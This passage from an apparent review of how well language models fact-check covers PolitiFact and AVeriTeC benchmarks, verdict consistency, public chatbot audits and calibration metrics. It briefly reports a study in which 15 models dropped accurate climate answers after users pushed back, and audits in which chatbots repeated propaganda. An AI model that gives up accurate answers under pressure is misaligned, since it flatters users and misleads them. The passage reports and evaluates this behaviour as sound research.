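A model can also rank claims roughly correctly by how misleading they are and still give poor verdicts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading PolitiFact claims were. The average score rose from 0.656 for true claims to 0.763 for mostly true, 0.873 for mostly false and 0.918 for false ones. With a cut-off of 0.86 dividing the scores into two verdicts, the model correctly classified 92.3% of the false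 and mostly false claims but only 52.2% of the true and mostly true ones, for a macro F1 of 0.698.

A model's accuracy also depends on how researchers count answers of "not enough information". Suppose a model gives a definite verdict on 80 of 100 claims, gets 72 of them right and abstains on the other 20. Its accuracy is 72% if abstentions count as errors and 90% if the researchers drop them. Both figures are valid, but readers need to know which one a paper reports, and the 90% is hard to interpret without the share of claims the model answered. Datasets such as FEVER and AVeriTeC have a gold label for insufficient evidence, so an abstention can be correct there, but PolitiFact has no such label.

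### Fifteen models on PolitiFact claims

DeVerna and colleagues published the largest recent comparison with professional verdicts in November 2025. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, released in 2024 and early 2025. They sampled 6,153 claims from across the years of PolitiFact's archive and kept the 6,137 for which every model returned a usable answer. The models saw each claim with the name of whoever made it and definitions of PolitiFact's six labels. They could also abstain, but the researchers still counted those claims, so abstaining lowered a model's recall without affecting its precision.

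The test gave models the claim alone, then the claim with summaries of PolitiFact articles. Some models could also search the web. The results include macro F1 scores for nine set-ups.

| Model | Claim only | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
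| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Without search or summaries, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32. The gold label was "False" for 1,931 of the claims, so always answering "False" would have given an accuracy of 31%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the standard models, reached 32%, and GPT-4o reached 27%. Always answering "False" would have scored only 0.08 on macro F1, so the models did have some information about the claims, but not enough to place them on a six-point scale.

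Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did little better than standard models. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.06 higher than DeepSeek-V3, but the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.03 lower than the standard one. This makes sense if the models mostly lacked facts, since longer reasoning can't supply the voting record or budget figure a verdict depends on.

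Search greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's models, with GPT-4o gaining 0.50. Both Gemini models scored slightly lower with search on, and they almost never cited a web page, which suggests that they made little use of it. GPT-4o Search cited at least one page in 64% of its answers, and in 46% it linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim, so some of its improvement must come from looking up the published verdict.

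In the condition with summaries, the researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles and stored the results in a searchable database. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. For each claim, the system retrieved the three, six or nine most similar summaries, and the one about the claim itself was among the top three 96% of the time.

With these summaries in the prompt, GPT-4o reached 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that leading models can match evidence to the right label when they have good information, and that their limitation is access to information. The experiment supports this only in part, because a model could score well by finding the summary that matched the claim and copying the label at its end, without weighing any evidence. Deleting the bracketed verdict would have been a useful but incomplete control, because GPT-3.5 had been told to include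 each article's main conclusion in its summary.

Finding an existing fact-check is still useful, since false claims often come back. Llama 3.2 3B scored no higher than 0.44 even when given the verdicts, so the task isn't trivial for a small model. But the 0.90 score doesn't show how well a model would judge a claim that nobody has checked yet, and DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test breaking news.

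### Two, three and five labels

In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) measured how much coarser labels make it easier for models to agree with human verdicts. They collected 17,856 PolitiFact claims by public figures and tested four Llama 3 models on the same claims with three sets of labels. The five-label set merged "Pants on Fire" into "False". The three-label set also merged "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False", leaving "Half True" on its own. The two-label set counted "Half True" as true. Each model answered three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

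The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had these macro F1 scores. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how far the model got with web evidence on a scale from chance (0%) to a perfect score (100%).

| Labels | Chance | Claim only | With web evidence | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.200 | 0.314 | 0.351 | 19% |
| Three | 0.333 | 0.524 | 0.550 | 33% |
| Two | 0.500 | 0.722 | 0.747 | 49% |

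Part of the rise from 0.351 to 0.747 comes from the better odds of guessing correctly among fewer labels. The last column roughly corrects for this, and its value still more than doubles. The model often placed a claim on the correct side of the scale but was less accurate on the finer steps, such as whether an omission makes a claim "Mostly True" or only "Half True".

The two-label scores need some caution because at least one of the accuracy and micro F1 columns must contain an error. Micro F1 is a version of F1 that pools all the answers, and it must equal accuracy when every claim has exactly one label. The two match in the paper's results for five and three labels. With two labels, Llama 3.3 70B has a micro F1 of 0.747 and an accuracy of 0.734, and the gap for the smallest model is 0.09 with evidence and 0.12 without.

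*Improving the fact-checking performance of language models* (Kumar, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between two datasets. Models that were only prompted reached a macro F1 of at most 0.22 on LIAR-RAW, which has six labels, and 0.62 on RAW-FC, which has three. Training raised the best scores to 0.54 and 0.88. The two datasets contain different claims, so the number of labels may not be the only cause of the difference. The Llama study avoided this problem by relabelling the same claims.

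### AVeriTeC and the need for evidence

A model can reach the right verdict by luck or from memory. The organisers of the AVeriTeC competitions, in which teams build systems that retrieve evidence and judge real claims, therefore give credit for a correct verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. In 2025 they measured this with Ev2R, a method in which a language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks how many of them the retrieved evidence supports:

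evidence recall = facts supported by the retrieved evidence / all facts in the annotators' evidence

The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims with a correct verdict and an evidence recall above 0.5. Suppose the annotators' evidence on the Alder bridge consists of three facts: journeys took 40 minutes before the opening, 20 in the first month and 34 a year later. A system that answered "refuted" and found only the survey would get no credit, because it covered only one of the three facts. If it gave the same answer but found only the council's press release, it would cover two facts and get full credit, even though the press release alone supports the claim. The rule makes lucky verdicts less likely to count, but it can't ensure that the evidence justifies the verdict.

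The choice of evidence measure greatly affects scores. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winner of the first competition scored 63%. The 2025 winner scored 33%. The score fell because the organisers had changed the task, not because systems had become worse. They used a different evidence measure, collected new claims, and required every system to use a freely downloadable model and check each claim in under a minute on a single graphics card.

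*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) reprints the scores of five 2025 systems under the old and new measures. Ullrich and Drchal's own system won under the new measure with 0.33 but would have come fourth under the old one with 0.41. The system with the highest score under the old measure, 0.49, came last under the new one with 0.20. The old measure compared wording and barely correlated with human ratings of the evidence. Akhtar and colleagues found that the new measure had a correlation of about 0.40 with ratings of how fully a system's evidence covered the annotators' evidence, which is better but still modest.

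The 2026 competition allowed commercial models again, so its results give some idea of what newer ones can do. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports how six teams scored on 352 claims that combine text and images, with the evidence threshold lowered to 0.3. The winning system, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.55. One built on the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.54, one on GPT-5.1 scored 0.35, and the organisers' baseline, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.11. The winning team also found the most evidence, partly because it re-scraped web pages that the organisers' software had failed to read.

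These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025 because the claims, the threshold and the hardware rules all changed. No one seems to have repeated DeVerna and colleagues' six-label test with 2026 models, so their figures for unaided models come from an earlier generation. GPT-5.4 mini's score of 0.698 can't replace those figures because it comes from a two-label task without "Half True" claims and depends on where the researchers placed the cut-off.

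The recent studies do agree that retrieval is important. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced retrieved evidence with the annotators' own, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across models. Pavlíček and colleagues first gave their system small collections of only annotated evidence, then had it search the full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset.

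### Recognising insufficient evidence

Newer systems have made little progress on claims that the evidence doesn't settle. In 2025, no AVeriTeC system scored above 0.1 on either "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". In 2026, the two leading teams scored 0.00 and 0.05 on claims with not enough evidence, but above 0.55 on both supported and refuted claims. The winner scored 0.29 on conflicting evidence, but that means only two correct answers, since there were about seven such claims. Because these labels are rare, ignoring them barely lowers a team's score, and some 2025 teams left them out altogether.

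Akhtar and colleagues partly rule out the possibility that systems score low on these labels simply because they find different evidence from the annotators. The researchers asked people to choose a verdict based on the evidence a system had retrieved, then compared it with the system's verdict. When people thought the evidence supported the claim, the system agreed 80% of the time. When people thought the evidence was insufficient, the system agreed only 24% of the time and otherwise mostly returned a definite verdict. When people thought the evidence conflicted, the system agreed 6% of the time and answered "refuted" 65% of the time. The sample was small, at 198 judgements, but the differences are large.

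DeVerna and colleagues also tested whether models abstain when the evidence is insufficient. Instead of using a gold label, they counted the evidence as sufficient if the retrieved summaries included the one about the claim, which happened in 97% of cases. The models gave a definite verdict on about 90% of claims, so they were usually "right" not to abstain. But they often failed to abstain when the matching summary was missing, and many of their abstentions came when it was present. The test is rough because a model might be able to judge a claim without the summary.

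Models also abstain when they shouldn't. With the small collections of annotated evidence, the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested answered "not enough information" on 34 claims whose gold label was supported or refuted. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of these claims. It abstained on 15 of them. On the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, but the software around it changed the answer because the reply broke a rule, such as the requirement to cite a passage that agrees with the verdict.

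One of the 18 concerned the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model had the right passage and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The software found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". An accuracy score counts this as one error, just as it would if the model had misread the passage. On the AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points.

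### Claims with published fact-checks

Most benchmark claims come from fact-checks that are already online, so a model may match the human verdict because it saw the article in training or found it through search. Comparing the two PolitiFact studies shows the effect of search. Sahitaj and colleagues blocked well-known American fact-checking sites and removed any search result that contained words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". Web evidence then raised their best model's five-label score by only 0.04. In the other study, GPT-4o could find PolitiFact's own articles, and its six-label score rose by 0.50. The studies used different models and search tools, and Llama received only ten short snippets from one unrefined query, so the published verdicts probably explain a good part of the difference but may not explain all of it.

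A benchmark's evidence can reveal the verdict even when the designers have tried to prevent this. AVeriTeC's annotated evidence consists of questions and answers, and Pavlíček and colleagues point out that an annotator's answer can restate the fact-checker's conclusion. A test that uses this evidence may therefore measure whether a model can recognise a stated conclusion, much as with the PolitiFact summaries.

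The effect of training data is harder to isolate. The Llama models' knowledge ends in December 2023 and the claims they judged end in January 2024, so PolitiFact had published nearly all of the verdicts before the cut-off. But the models that DeVerna and colleagues tested should have scored far above 0.32 from the claim alone if they had memorised PolitiFact's ratings well. Their scores were also largely stable from year to year. Exposure evidently doesn't let a model reproduce an exact rating on a six-point scale. It might help more with a true-or-false verdict, because the model would only need to recall vaguely that somebody debunked the claim.

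Cues in the wording of claims can also raise scores, a known problem with FEVER. On ClimateCheck, a dataset of climate claims from social media, Usmanova and colleagues trained a Longformer model to predict verdicts from the claims alone. Its accuracy was 61.8%, higher than that of language models that read retrieved evidence.

The most direct way to rule out memorisation is to test models on claims from after their training. The 2025 AVeriTeC claims date from 2024, but Qwen3-14B, the model in the winning system, came out in 2025 and could have been trained on the fact-checks. Cao and colleagues split their test claims at January 2025, the cut-off for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The winning system scored 0.53 on the earlier claims and 0.73 on the later ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find. But there were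 only 22 later claims, so the margin of error on the 0.73 is nearly 0.20 either way, about the size of the difference. Ghafoor and colleagues tested three models on ten false scientific claims from 2025 and 2026. All three still labelled most of the claims "incorrect", but a model inclined to give that answer would have done the same.

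## Repeated questioning and audits of public chatbots

Benchmark scores often rest on a single answer to each claim. But a language model's output is partly random, so a user who asks the same question twice can get two different verdicts. Verdict consistency is how often a model gives the same verdict when asked about the same claim again. To measure it, a tester can send an identical prompt several times, reword the claim while keeping its meaning, or repeat the question days or weeks later.

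Rewording a claim can change which verdict is correct. The question "Did the Alder bridge halve the morning commute?" should get the same verdict as the original claim. "The Alder bridge has shortened the morning commute" should get a different one, because the later survey found an average of 34 minutes, six fewer than before the bridge opened, so the commute was shorter but not halved. A tester who treated that sentence as a paraphrase would count a correct change of verdict as an inconsistency.

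### Identical verdicts over several runs

For repeated runs, a simple measure is the share of claims on which every run gives the same verdict. Suppose that on some claim a model gives each possible verdict i with probability p_i, and that the runs are independent. The chance that k runs all agree is

C_k = Σ p_i^k

If a model chooses between two labels and picks the right one 80% of the time, three independent runs all agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.512 + 0.008 = 0.52. The 0.008 is the probability that all three are wrong.

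The number of runs matters a good deal, as the same model shows:

| Runs | All verdicts identical | Majority verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 52% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 9 | 13% | 98% |

A consistency figure from three runs therefore can't be compared with one from nine. The share of matching pairs of runs avoids this problem, since its expected value here is 68% however many runs there are. Three runs can also miss rare lapses, because a model that departs from its usual verdict 5% of the time will still give three identical answers on about 86% of claims.

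Taking the majority verdict raises accuracy in this example, but it hides the variation that a user who asks once would face. It also lowers accuracy on claims the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority of three runs is right 35% of the time.

This assumes that the model is equally likely to be right on every claim. Another model might always be right on 80 claims out of 100 and always wrong on the other 20. Its accuracy is also 80%, but it is perfectly consistent. Accuracy doesn't determine consistency, so researchers have to measure both.

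### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The model gives each candidate for the next word a score z_i, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the probabilities. If the verdict were a single word and the model favoured the right one by 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1, the odds would be 16 to 1 at 0.5 and over a million to 1 at 0.1. Three runs would all give the same verdict 83% of the time at 0.5 and almost always at 0.1. At a temperature of 2, the odds would fall to 2 to 1 and the three runs would agree 33% of the time. A lower temperature makes the model give its most probable verdict more often, whether or not that verdict is correct.

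Even a very low temperature doesn't guarantee identical verdicts when the model writes some reasoning first. If two possible next words are nearly tied, at 51% and 49%, lowering the temperature to 0.1 only moves them to about 60% and 40%. A long answer can contain many near ties, and two runs that choose different words at one of them may reach different verdicts.

### Stable and wrong

Ghafoor and colleagues ran every prompt three times on their 84 false health claims, at a temperature of 0.1. They varied the evidence (the full study or selected passages from it) and the instructions (short or detailed). In each cell below, the first figure is how often the model gave the expected verdict, "incorrect", and the second is the share of claims on which all three runs agreed.

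| Evidence and instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full study, short | 19.8% / 87.8% | 32.5% / 71.4% | 39.7% / 81.0% |
| Full study, detailed | 44.6% / 100% | 74.6% / 72.6% | 73.4% / 85.7% |
| Passages, short | 34.5% / 95.2% | 42.5% / 77.4% | 31.7% / 79.8% |
| Passages, detailed | 48.0% / 97.6% | 69.0% / 95.2% | 77.0% / 86.9% |

With the full study and detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 was perfectly consistent but gave the expected verdict only about 45% of the time. GPT-5 was consistent on 73% of the claims and gave the expected verdict in 75% of runs, so choosing the more consistent model would have meant choosing the one that was wrong more often. Claude called 39% of the claims correct in every run, so a user who checked one of those answers by asking again would have seen the same mistake. Agreement among runs does not show that a verdict is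 correct, although it may still carry some information about a model's confidence.

GPT-5 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 73% of claims. If the probability of each verdict had been the same for every claim, the runs would have agreed on only about 42%, so GPT-5's verdicts were fairly stable for most claims and varied mainly on a minority.

Changing the instructions made a much larger difference than repeating the prompt. When GPT-5 was given the full study, switching from short to detailed instructions raised its rate of expected verdicts from 32.5% to 74.6%, while its consistency barely changed. It answered "not enough information" in 46.8% of runs with the short instructions and 9.5% with the detailed ones. Repeating a single prompt would not have revealed this difference. Since every claim was false, the detailed instructions may simply have made GPT-5 more likely to reject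 claims.

### Other wordings, other languages and pushback

Evidence on how rewording or translating a claim affects verdicts is thinner. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) cites two studies in which language models' fact-checking performance varied across languages. A difference in accuracy means that some verdicts changed, but verdicts can also change when accuracy stays the same. A model could be right on 70 of 100 claims in both English and Turkish, and still give different verdicts on as many as 60 of the claims. Measuring consistency requires comparing the verdicts on each claim in both languages.

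Chatbots' verdicts on political claims may differ between languages. A study in *Nature*, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. They measured how favourable the answers were, not verdicts on factual claims. *Asymmetric propagation of positive misinformation and foreign influence audits* comes closer to measuring verdicts, since it examines four models' favouritism towards world leaders, how language affects it and how far it carries over into belief in misinformation.

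A user can also change a verdict by arguing. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models gave accurate answers about the climate but abandoned them after users pushed back. A consistency test that sends each claim in a fresh conversation would not detect this weakness.

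However, a second answer can be better than the first. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots' answers usually improve when he asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. His request directs the model to the evidence, whereas a user who insists on a false claim adds no evidence. Counting every changed verdict as a failure would ignore this difference.

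### Full Fact's daily questions

Tests of public chatbots face complications that laboratory tests can avoid. The company may update the model, the chatbot may find different web pages from one day to the next, and the right answer may change.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, fact-checkers and data scientists at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions. To be consistent, a chatbot should give "materially the same answer" when a question is repeated over time or reworded. For this first report, the team annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

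Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. Models were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and in one of these a model abandoned a coherent answer. Other weaknesses could persist from day to day without lowering a consistency score. Some chatbots gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations.

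Timeliness and consistency can conflict. If the government changes a benefit rate on Sunday night, a chatbot that still gives the old figure on Monday is consistent but wrong. Scoring such a question fairly requires a benchmark answer for each date.

A chatbot's answers can also change from day to day by chance. The model in the earlier example, which is right 80% of the time, would switch between right and wrong from one day to the next 32% of the time even if nobody had altered it. If a tester records only one answer a day, a mistake on Sunday and a correct answer on Monday could reflect either an update or chance. Asking several times each day would help to distinguish the two.

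For an analysis published in August, Full Fact (2026) staff asked chatbots about fake content and false claims before and after the charity published its own articles on them. Multiple models gave misinformation in both periods. Publishing a fact-check evidently doesn't ensure that a chatbot will find it or rely on it, even though access to PolitiFact's articles helped models a great deal in benchmark tests.

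### Thirty questions about propaganda

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested six chatbots with internet access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed it had and asked why. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to each chatbot by hand.

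NPR compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks on three criteria: whether the opening answered the question correctly or challenged its false premise, whether the answer accurately analysed the premise or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three counted as a debunk, and one that met none counted as a complete failure. Answers that met one or two were "muddled", which also counted as a type of failure.

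On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six chatbots challenged the premise. Meta AI did worse on a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

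That answer shows how much the scoring rules matter. A Google spokesman objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a caveat is better than none, but doubted that it helps a reader who must first scroll through repeated disinformation. Both points are reasonable, and a single debunking rate can't show how much credit a late caveat deserves.

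NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. The chatbots left a false narrative entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of search links did. The AI summaries above those links did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives they covered, while Bing's mostly failed to.

### What small question sets can establish

One false answer proves that a chatbot can make a particular kind of mistake. When an audit has only a few dozen questions, experts can read every answer in full, notice a caveat late in a long answer and trace a false statement to its source. They can also ask about recent events, so the model is less likely to have memorised the answers in training.

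Small sets are much worse for estimating how often mistakes happen. Suppose one chatbot debunks 75% of 30 narratives. Even if the questions were a random sample, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 15 percentage points, so small differences between chatbots could easily be due to chance. The true margin is wider because the 30 questions concern only 15 stories, and a chatbot that is misled about a story in one wording may well be misled in the other.

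Repeating questions doesn't solve this problem, because 70 daily answers to a question about voter ID would show a lot about how a chatbot handles that question but nothing about the thousands nobody asked. Even if a chatbot correctly answered all 22 questions in a random set, its failure rate across all the questions the set was drawn from could still be as high as 13%.

Testers choose the questions for a purpose. Google called the NPR and NewsGuard questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as a failure rate for ordinary users, but it doesn't excuse a false answer to a question somebody might ask. The NPR set also contained only false narratives, so the test couldn't show whether a chatbot rejects true stories too.

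Larger audits reduce random error, but their results still depend on what counts as failure. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. Neither rate is comparable with NPR's, because NPR judged only the gist and central facts of each answer.

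Publishing the questions can spoil them for later use. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said some of its responses had already changed. Anyone who repeated those questions might see an improvement that didn't extend to similar stories. A long-running benchmark therefore needs some questions the companies haven't seen.

### Grok's answers on X

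Researchers can avoid hand-picking questions by studying those that real users ask. On the social network X, people can tag the chatbot Grok under a post to ask whether the post is true, and Grok replies publicly. Bobek and her co-authors collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025. Users asked Grok to verify something in 17.8% of the prompts. Most prompts were not in English, whereas the NPR test used only English.

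In *Fact-check?*, Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren used a sample of verification requests from January and February 2026. Of the posts on which Grok gave a true or false verdict, it called 51.4% true. Only 8% of the verdicts in a collection from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". A test built from published fact-checks, or from known propaganda, therefore leaves out much of what people want to verify.

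Human verdicts to compare with Grok's are hard to find in these data. In X's Community Notes system, volunteers write notes on posts and other volunteers rate them. Of the 29,294 posts in the final sample, 84.4% had no note at all, and only 968 (3.3%) had a note that X displayed to readers.

The displayed notes are also one-sided, because X's rules prevent it from displaying notes in which contributors judge a post not misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the sampled posts. If researchers compared Grok only with displayed notes, they would have no human verdicts of "true" for it to match.

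A note can object to a post without contradicting Grok's verdict on it. X displayed 171 notes on posts that Grok had judged true, and Wack and Warren had another model, Claude, classify what each note objected to. Claude classified 57.3% as disputing the post's central claim and 37.4% as objecting to something else, such as the framing, missing context or a minor detail. Nobody checked these classifications by hand, so the shares are approximate.

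These data also provide an unplanned test of consistency, because different users sometimes asked about the same post. Grok gave 23,572 true or false verdicts on 19,042 posts, and 233 of the posts received both. That is 1.2% of all the posts, but most posts had only one verdict in the sample and so could not show a conflict. At most 4,530 posts had two or more verdicts, so at least 5% of those received conflicting ones. Some of the conflicts may be coding errors, because Claude coded Grok's replies as true or false, and in a check it differed from human coders on 3% to 4% of the replies that both had coded as true or false. Users may also have asked about different parts of a post, or Grok may have had newer information the second time.

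Wack and Warren used a second model, Perplexity, to check Grok's verdicts on more posts. When Perplexity could resolve the claim, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. They point out that such agreement rates overstate accuracy if both models make the same mistakes, which seems likely when both search the same web.

In a study that *Fact-check?* summarises, Renault and colleagues instead hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3, an earlier version, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Because the fact-checkers disagreed so often, a single fact-checker's verdict is a weak standard for deciding whether a chatbot is right on posts like these. The similar rates don't establish that Grok-3 was as accurate as the fact-checkers,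 because people and models can disagree at similar rates for different reasons.

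## Scoring how uncertain a model is about its verdict

A fact-checker who uses a language model has to decide which of its verdicts to check first. To help with this, researchers score how certain the model is about each verdict, using its internal probabilities, its stated confidence or how much its answers vary over several runs. Repeated runs can miss errors, because the model may give the same wrong verdict every time. Whichever score they use, researchers have to test whether the verdicts scored as more certain are right more often.

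### Predictive entropy

Just before a model writes its verdict, it gives every candidate word a raw score, known as a logit. Sun and colleagues took the logits for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral", converted them into three probabilities that add up to 1, and calculated the predictive entropy:

u = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the probability of verdict i. Suppose a model reads the claim about the Alder bridge and gives "refuted" a probability of 0.7, "not enough information" 0.2 and "supported" 0.1. The three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Entropy ranges from 0, when one verdict has all the probability, to ln 3, or about 1.10, when the three are equally likely.

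Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, not exactly how doubtful the leading verdict is. A model that splits all its probability equally between "supported" and "refuted" has an entropy of 0.69. That is lower than 0.80, even though its leading verdict has a probability of only 50% instead of 70%. An equal split between "refuted" and "not enough information" would also give 0.69, so entropy alone can't distinguish uncertainty between opposite verdicts from uncertainty about whether the evidence is sufficient.

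Using only three logits also discards information. If the three verdicts had 7%, 2% and 1% of the total probability and unrelated words had the other 90%, the entropy would still be 0.80. This could happen when a model is about to start its answer with a phrase such as "Based on the evidence" instead of a label.

Predictive entropy needs only one run, but it requires the model's logits or token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these, but commercial services often hide them. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reviewed the main services in March 2026 and found that Anthropic's Claude models provided no token probabilities and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 provided them only with reasoning switched off.

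Verdict probabilities can be useless for measuring uncertainty even when they are available. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini analyse 500 claims from FEVER and 500 from SciFact, then give each a verdict in a fixed format. The probability of the verdict word was above 0.999 for at least 99.4% of the claims. With three possible verdicts, the entropy would then be below 0.01 nats for nearly every claim, whether the verdict was right or wrong.

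AUROC shows whether the remaining differences in confidence helped tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the model scored 0.523 on FEVER and 0.511 on SciFact. Three Qwen3.5 models scored between 0.32 and 0.49, so their probabilities tended to be higher on wrong verdicts.

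This is probably largely because the model writes its analysis before its verdict. Once the analysis points to "refuted", the model is almost certain to write that word next, however poor the analysis is. The models that Sun and colleagues tested gave the verdict first, which should reduce the problem.

Qi and colleagues looked for signs of error in the analysis instead, such as steps whose conclusions disagree with the final verdict and quotations that don't appear in the source. A simple statistical model that combined these signs reached an AUROC of 0.737 on FEVER and 0.910 on SciFact. Unlike the token probabilities, this statistical model needs labelled examples.

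### Stated confidence and sampled answers

The other two kinds of score need only the model's text, so they work with any chatbot. A user can ask the model to state its confidence, from 0 to 1, along with its verdict. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, used a 14-level scale of decisiveness for some models and converted the levels to numbers. Stated confidence is easy to collect, but it is also generated text and need not match the probabilities behind the verdict.

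A single confidence score also doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other verdicts. If a model states 70% confidence in "refuted", the entropy could be anywhere from 0.61, if one alternative has the other 30%, to 0.82, if the two alternatives split it equally.

When sampling answers, a tester runs the same prompt several times and uses the share of runs that gave each verdict in place of p_i. Ten runs that split 7, 2 and 1 again give an entropy of 0.80 nats. Three runs are too few for a fine scale, because the entropy can only be 0, 0.64 or 1.10. A model with underlying probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would give three identical verdicts 35% of the time and so appear completely certain. A low temperature also pushes the entropy towards zero.

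Abbasli and colleagues combined the approaches. They split a model's answer into single claims and scored each one:

confidence = α × (share of sampled answers containing the claim) + (1 − α) × (verification score)

The verification score is the stated confidence or, for open models, an average based on token probabilities. The researchers chose the weight α separately for each model. The best value varied a lot, so neither signal was reliably better.

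### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the verdicts with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. A tester sorts the verdicts into groups, or bins, by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps according to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

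Suppose a model gives verdicts on 100 claims. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The error is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the claims, or 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

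Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_j − z_j)²

Each correct verdict at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The sum for the 100 claims is 22.2, which gives a score of 0.222. Lower is better for both measures.

A model's confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for every verdict, so it can't be used to pick out the doubtful ones. The model in the example is right on 69 of the 100 claims, so the three options compare as follows.

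| Confidence on the two groups | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as stated | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 69% on every claim | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 75% and 60%, corrected | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

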